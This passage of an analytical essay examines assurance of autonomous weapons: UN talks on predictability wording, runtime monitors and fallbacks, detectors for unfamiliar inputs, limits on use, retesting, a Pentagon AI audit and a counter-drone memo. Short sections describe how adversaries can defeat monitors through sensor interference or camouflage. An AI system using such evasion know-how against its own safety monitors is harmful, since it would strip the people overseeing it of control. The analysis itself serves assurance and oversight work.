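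The United States is not a party to the protocol, but its policy requires legal reviews of weapons. Ukraine's delegate said at UN talks in 2026 that some countries outside the protocol have effective reviews while some parties have none (transcribed in United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Governments conduct the reviews themselves and rarely publish them, so outsiders usually can't check what evidence the lawyers saw.

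Software updates make it hard to decide when a weapon needs a new legal review. Britain proposed a new review after changes with a "material impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Under that proposal, retraining a target recogniser could trigger a review every week. A practical solution would be for lawyers to approve a range of performance in advance and review the weapon again only if retesting shows that its performance falls outside that range.

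Britain's Ministry of Defence issued its main rules on military AI, Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. They implement the ministry's five ethical principles for AI. One of these, reliability, requires AI systems to perform within acceptable limits and teams to keep reviewing and testing those limits, particularly when a system learns or moves to a new setting. The rules also make named senior officers responsible for AI in their parts of the ministry. Like Directive 3000.09, they leave those who assess each system to decide what failure rate is acceptable.

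### What the UN talks agreed

CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the draft on autonomous weapons that government experts were working on in December 2025 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, included testing with realistic simulations of operational use. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, a few participants objected because the draft recommended testing and legal reviews instead of requiring them.

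By July 2026 the draft had become more demanding. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes draft provisions for testing in realistic and variable environments, and for target selection that is "adequately predictable and reliable". The ICRC urged governments to keep them.

In the last week of talks, from 31 August, governments argued over individual words. Australia and Mexico wanted the text to require "realistic" simulations, but Britain wanted simulations only "when necessary", because other evidence might be enough. Australia, Singapore and others wanted "adequately" or a similar word before "predictable". In a United Nations transcript from 3 September, the chair acknowledges that some delegations did not regard the disputed terms as agreed terms in humanitarian law.

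Early on 5 September, the experts adopted a final report that does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The organisation blames countries including Russia and the United States for weakening the text. Testing is not on its list of deletions. Legal reviews were still in the text on the last evening, when Turkey said that each country would conduct them according to its own obligations, according to a United Nations transcript.

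The objection to "reliable" has some merit, because the word means little without a failure rate and stated conditions. But the experts could have asked governments to specify both for each weapon, which would have been more useful than removing the word. The deletion doesn't change what the Pentagon requires of its own weapons under Directive 3000.09.

The convention's review conference in November gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). Governments could restore the language on reliability during those two years, but any of the convention's 128 parties can block the change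 because decisions require consensus.

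## Monitoring during operations: runtime checks, limits on use and retesting

The assurance case for the hypothetical munition holds only in daylight, over open farmland, with few other vehicles nearby. After an army fields the munition, fog may roll in, refugees may drive into the search area, or engineers may change the software. The army therefore needs a way to detect when the evidence behind the assurance case no longer applies, and a plan for what the weapon should do then.

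### The monitor and the fallback

In runtime assurance, a monitor watches a system in use and hands control to a simpler, trusted fallback when the system is about to cross a limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with a case from May 2016. A student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled the jet out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

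In that case the monitor was supervising a person, but it can supervise software in the same way. To keep a drone inside its permitted area, engineers would need four parts:

1. The complex controller, which may include neural networks, proposes a course many times a second. Nobody has proved that its proposals are safe.
2. The monitor takes the drone's position and speed and calculates whether the drone could still turn back in time after following the proposal for one more moment.
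3. The switching rule lets the proposal through if the drone could still turn back, and otherwise gives control to the fallback.
4. The fallback, a short piece of ordinary code, turns the drone as tightly as it can and flies it back towards the middle of the area.

The switch has to happen well before the boundary, while the drone still has room to turn. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. A drone flying at 50 metres per second that can turn at 2 g needs about 127 metres to turn away. If the switch takes half a second, the drone covers another 25 metres, and its position estimate may be off by 30 metres. The monitor therefore has to trigger the switch about 180 metres from the boundary.

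Engineers call this design the Simplex architecture. They have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the fallback, and they don't have to repeat that work when they change the complex controller. An army that updates its drones every week could keep the same proven boundary check throughout. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback can also be much less capable than the controller it replaces. A drone's fallback, for example, has to fly it home but doesn't have to find howitzers. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with runtime assurance.

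A monitor that interferes too often would be a nuisance in combat. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), Auto GCAS acts only after the point at which a human pilot would have pulled up, and it contains no machine learning. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer monitor that intervenes gradually, mixing the pilot's command with the fallback's and giving the fallback more weight as the aircraft nears a limit. In 14 scenarios over five flights on the X-62A, the modified F-16 mentioned earlier, the monitor kept the aircraft within every limit, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, g-force or position.

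Fourteen successes alone would support only the claim that the system fails less than about 19% of the time. Most of the confidence comes from the mathematics, which depends on an accurate model of the aircraft and accurate sensor readings. An enemy can interfere with those readings. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper on radio networks, found that existing guarantees assume the monitor's errors are zero or random, rather than caused by an adversary.

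### Why an attack is harder to guard than a flight path

Most work on runtime assurance protects the vehicle from collisions and unsafe manoeuvres, according to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026). Engineers can express those dangers in numbers. For example, an altimeter measures a jet's height, and a system can use physics to predict where the jet will be in five seconds. If the jet is about to hit the ground, pulling up is almost always the right response.

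A monitor has no instrument like the altimeter for checking a decision to attack. It would have to determine whether the object below is a troop carrier or a bus, which is the recogniser's job. If engineers had a simple, proven program that could tell the two apart, they would use it as the recogniser. Looking ahead doesn't help either, because physics can't be used to predict what kind of vehicle an object will turn out to be.

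The obvious fallback is to hold fire. This is usually acceptable for a drone hunting howitzers, because the drone can circle or fly home and the loss is limited to a missed howitzer. But a ship that holds fire when a missile is ten seconds away may be lost. Any fallback must also take effect before the warhead detonates.

Simple code can check the circumstances of an attack, such as the place, the time and whether an abort signal has arrived. A separate program can check whether the images fed to the image-recognition software resemble those it was trained on.

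### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

As an image passes through a neural network, each layer turns it into a new list of numbers. One common kind of detector stores the lists produced by the training images and measures how far a new image's list is from the nearest stored list. If the distance exceeds a threshold, it reports the image as unfamiliar.

An input can be unfamiliar to a system and still fall inside its operational design domain. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a car that reads European traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the car's domain, whereas a rare European sign is inside it, but the recogniser may have been trained on too few examples to learn it. Poor training can also leave gaps where there were plenty of examples. A munition can therefore fail on a howitzer under a net in clear daylight, well within its approved conditions, if its makers had only three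 photographs of that howitzer under a net.

The recogniser's own confidence is a poor guide here. *GURU* (2026) cites work by Ovadia and colleagues showing that a model's estimates of its uncertainty get worse when the data shift, which is when an independent check matters most. A distance-based detector also cannot detect concept shift, one of the kinds of distribution shift described earlier, because a captured tank looks exactly as it did when the enemy owned it.

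Detectors sometimes miss unfamiliar inputs and sometimes stop the weapon on familiar ones. Suppose a weapon will make 1,000 engagements, 200 of them outside its design domain. It fails in 1% of engagements inside the domain and 30% of those outside. A monitor stops 80% of the engagements outside the domain and mistakenly stops 5% of those inside.

| | Inside the domain | Outside the domain | Total |
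|---|---|---|---|
| Engagements | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Failures without the monitor | 8 | 60 | 68 |
| Engagements the monitor stops | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Stopped engagements that would have gone right | 39.6 | 112 | about 152 |
| Failures that remain | 7.6 | 12 | about 20 |

The monitor cuts failures from 68 to about 20, but it also stops about 152 engagements that would have succeeded, or roughly three for every failure it prevents. Whether it is worth using depends on what the failures are. If they are attacks on buses, nearly any commander should accept the lost engagements. If they are misses in an empty field, the force saves some munitions but loses 152 hits, which is hard to justify. With a working radio link, the weapon can also pass the 200 stopped cases to an operator, who may be able to approve many of those that would have succeeded.

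The calculation assumes that the monitor is as likely to catch dangerous outside cases as harmless ones. It may not be, because when a bus closely resembles a troop carrier, the recogniser can misidentify it and the detector can fail to flag it as unfamiliar. If the monitor still stops 160 outside cases, but these include only 30 of the 60 that would have failed, about 38 failures remain. The 80% figure also comes from tests that cover only the unfamiliar things testers thought to include. A detector that catches 80% of snow scenes may catch a much smaller share of scenes with smoke.

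An enemy can exploit the monitor as well. If new camouflage pushed 800 of the 1,000 engagements outside the domain, the weapon would fail 242 times without a monitor and about 50 times with one. But the weapon with the monitor would attack only 350 times, so the enemy would have prevented most of the attacks by using camouflage nets.

### Limits on area, time, targets and number of attacks

Commanders can avoid many unfamiliar situations by restricting where and when they use the weapon. Each limit is meant to keep use close to the conditions covered in testing, but it also gives the enemy some advantage.

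A munition that searches a 10 by 10 km area will encounter about four times as many civilian vehicles as one that searches 5 by 5 km, and so make about four times as many false engagements. But a smaller area also gives the munition less time to find a moving target. A howitzer driving from the centre at 30 km/h can leave the smaller square in five minutes and the larger one in ten.

Limiting how long a munition can search makes it less likely that civilians will arrive after the last reconnaissance flight, but also less likely that the munition will find a hidden target. Limiting its use to daylight is a greater handicap. In Ukraine in December, a munition approved only for daylight would be unusable for about 16 hours a day, and the enemy would soon learn to move its guns in those hours.

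Limiting the type of target is probably the easiest way to protect civilians, provided that civilians don't own that type. The Harpy attacks radars that are transmitting, and civilians rarely have air defence radars. The enemy can avoid attack by switching its radars off, but then it can't use them to guide missiles, which is often the attacker's aim. A limit to "tracked howitzers" protects civilians less well, because the recognition software still has to distinguish a howitzer from a combine harvester.

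A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage from a failure, though it does not prevent the first error. In the earlier comparison, a drone with ten missiles and no radio link averaged 0.002 false engagements per mission, because it failed on 1 mission in 5,000 and then fired all ten. If its software allowed only two attacks per mission, the average would fall to 0.0004, less than half that of the drone whose operator approved every strike. Against a column of 20 tanks, though, the capped drone could fire only two of its ten missiles.

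Engineers can write most of these limits into ordinary code and prove that the code enforces them, as with the boundary check. Limits that exist only as orders depend on a tired crew remembering them. A commander may have good reason to lift a limit in an emergency, and the software should probably allow it. But it should also record who lifted the limit, because the test results no longer apply to how the weapon is used after that.

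### Retesting after an update

With runtime assurance, engineers don't have to recheck the boundary code after every update, but they still have to recheck the recogniser. Updating the recogniser can also make the detector unreliable, because the detector compares lists of numbers that the old network produced. Engineers then have to set its threshold again.

A retest can start with stored images, which are quick to rerun. The overall score is less useful than a comparison of individual errors, because it can hide new ones. Suppose the old version gets 300 of 10,000 images wrong and the new one 250. The new version may have corrected 130 errors and introduced 80 others. If 30 of those are buses labelled as troop carriers, the army should keep the old version. Engineers should look at every image on which the two versions disagree. They should also add each failure from the field to the stored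 set, so that retests show whether a later update has brought it back. They need a second set that nobody uses for training, because the network may have memorised the answers for images it was trained on.

Next, the army can send the update to a few units before the rest. If the update makes a drone fail on 10% of missions, a trial release to 30 drones flying one mission each has a 96% chance of showing at least one failure. If the failure rate has risen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, the chance is only 14%. A trial release is therefore likely to expose a disastrous update but will probably miss one that makes false engagements slightly more common. It works best if crews can reload the previous version in minutes.

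MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that Pentagon policies for major weapon programmes and the middle tier of acquisition, which take most of the money, largely lack the practices that fast-moving companies use, such as testing in repeated rounds and collecting users' comments throughout. Policies for software and urgent purchases contain some of these practices. The department agreed fully with seven of the auditors' 13 recommendations and partly with five. The Navy rejected the remaining one, which called for plans to formalise continuing input from users, saying that its policy already directs programmes to work with fleet operators.

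### Logs, incident reports and withdrawal

Hodge and colleagues want a system to keep checking that it meets its safety requirements in use, because conditions change during its life, and to log any violation that would invalidate the assurance case. For a munition, a useful record would include the software version, the image, the recogniser's score, the detector's distance, the position and the limits in force.

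The monitor's record of stopped engagements is useful even if nobody inspects the wreckage. In the example of 1,000 engagements, the monitor stopped 20% of them. If it suddenly stops 40%, and its two error rates have not changed, about 47% of engagements now fall outside the design domain, up from 20%. Staff would know within days that the enemy or the weather had changed, and could tighten the limits before counting any failures.

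Incident reports have to be specific, unlike the Army's vague warning to Patriot crews in 1991, and reach every unit that uses the same software. Crews also need to be able to report their mistakes without ruining their careers, or they will report only the ones that somebody else saw.

An army should decide in advance what result will make it withdraw approval for a weapon, because during a war there will always be a reason to keep using it. The hypothetical munition is allowed 2 false engagements per 1,000 missions, or about one in 500 missions. If the army agrees to withdraw it after four false engagements within 500 missions, a munition exactly at the permitted rate would have a 2% chance of being withdrawn, and one with five times that rate would have a chance of nearly 75%.

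That rule depends on someone discovering the false engagements. If the army learns of only one in four, the munition that is five times worse than allowed has about a 4% chance of triggering withdrawal. A low count of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the army also examines a sample of strikes that nobody complained about.

Officials can partly withdraw a system by narrowing its design domain, going back to the previous software or requiring a person to approve each attack, much as the Air Force did with the Patriot in 2003.

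### What the October 2026 audit found

A 2021 Pentagon memo set out six tenets of "Responsible AI", which stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report to Congress dated 14 October 2026, examined how far the Pentagon follows them. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one project each, including one on automatic target recognition.

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and four said theirs had not. Seven said staff would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Four said none of their project's requirements matched the tenets.

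The six are arguably more reassuring than the four who reported no risks, because any AI system has some risks in operational use and a team that has found them can plan for them. The four may have had harmless projects, or may not have looked. An answer of "don't know" does not mean "no", and some projects were at an early stage. But monitoring needs sensors, storage and a data link, which are hard to add later, so an official should know fairly early whether the design includes them.

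The audit can't show how common these gaps are. GAO chose ten of the 378 projects that the department had reported by February 2026, and warned against generalising from them. Officials answered between June and August 2025, more than a year before publication. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the ten bodies include the Defense Intelligence Agency and Cyber Command, so several answers may have little to do with weapons. The same blog reports that the Air Force complained that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms. This makes monitoring harder, because a detector of the kind described above needs access to the numbers inside the network.

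The auditors also examined the office in charge, using its documents and its officials' accounts. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten Responsible AI posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the 2022 plan were incomplete in April. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The department accepted the auditors' recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing, although officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganisation.

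Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets are a memo, not a department instruction. Hegseth has argued that in a race over military AI, moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, in effect rejects that choice, because he thinks responsible AI and AI that works in operations should be the same thing. Daniels's argument is stronger where monitoring is concerned, because a commander doesn't gain any speed by not knowing that a drone has stopped recognising tanks.

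### The counter-drone memo of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the fielding of counter-drone systems, which include jammers, guns and interceptors. According to ExecutiveGov, the memo requires officials to treat delay as a risk, use test results and approvals from other military services, and finish legal reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. If an approver doesn't act within 30 days, the requester must report the delay to the secretary's office.

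Under a Department of War memo, approvers will issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests point to "low or manageable risk". The services are not allowed to review a weapon's safety again if the system, its configuration and its "use case" are all the same, unless a material change has brought a new risk. The department described these rules in an announcement carried in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, and added that the memo doesn't authorise any compromise of public safety.

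Some counter-drone guns and interceptors can select targets, but many counter-drone systems are not autonomous weapons. A jammer, for example, doesn't select targets in the usual sense. Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised weapons from its senior review if they defend bases against objects, so the ordinary safety review matters even more for them.

The case for interim approvals is that a base without defences is also at risk. If an approver takes six months to reach certainty, the base goes undefended for six months, and people don't normally count that as the approver's mistake. A spokesman for the department's counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy" against a fast-moving threat (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Limited early use could also produce data that test ranges cannot, provided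 someone collects it.

The weakness is that "manageable" is not quantified. Suppose an interceptor has passed 60 trials without a failure, which supports a failure rate below about 5%. The base should then expect at most about 0.5 failures if it uses the interceptor ten times before the full review, but up to about 50 if it uses it 1,000 times. An interim approval should therefore expire after a set number of uses as well as a set time, and carry tighter limits than a full approval.

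The memo also puts pressure on approvers only to say yes. Someone who refuses a request has to send a signed explanation to the task force, whose job is to speed things up. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected copy of 5 November tells officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". Requiring written reasons for a refusal is a good idea, but written reasons for an approval would be just as useful to whoever investigates an accident later. People outside the base may also be at risk, since jamming can disrupt airliners' navigation. In November several agencies signed an agreement to counter drones without compromising civilian safety, according to Vincent (2026) in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*.

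The ban on repeat reviews is easier to defend. A second review of the same gun, with the same software and the same job, will usually find little new, and it takes up the time of experts, who are in short supply at the testing offices. The rules had also become too complicated. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) identified more than 20 department documents on the use of counter-drone systems in the United States, and some of their requirements contradicted one another.

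The rule's effect depends largely on what counts as a material change and who decides. Retraining a recogniser doesn't change how the gun looks, and a service in a hurry will be tempted to call it routine. It would be safer to treat every change to the recogniser as material until a retest shows otherwise. A weapon's risk can also change while the weapon stays the same, as it did with the Patriot at Dhahran. A gun that was safe on a desert range may not be safe beside an airport, and an enemy who has studied it for six months may have learned how to make it fire at the wrong target. The rule would allow a new review in all of these cases if "use case" covers the surroundings and the enemy's methods, but in almost none of them if it means only "shooting down drones".
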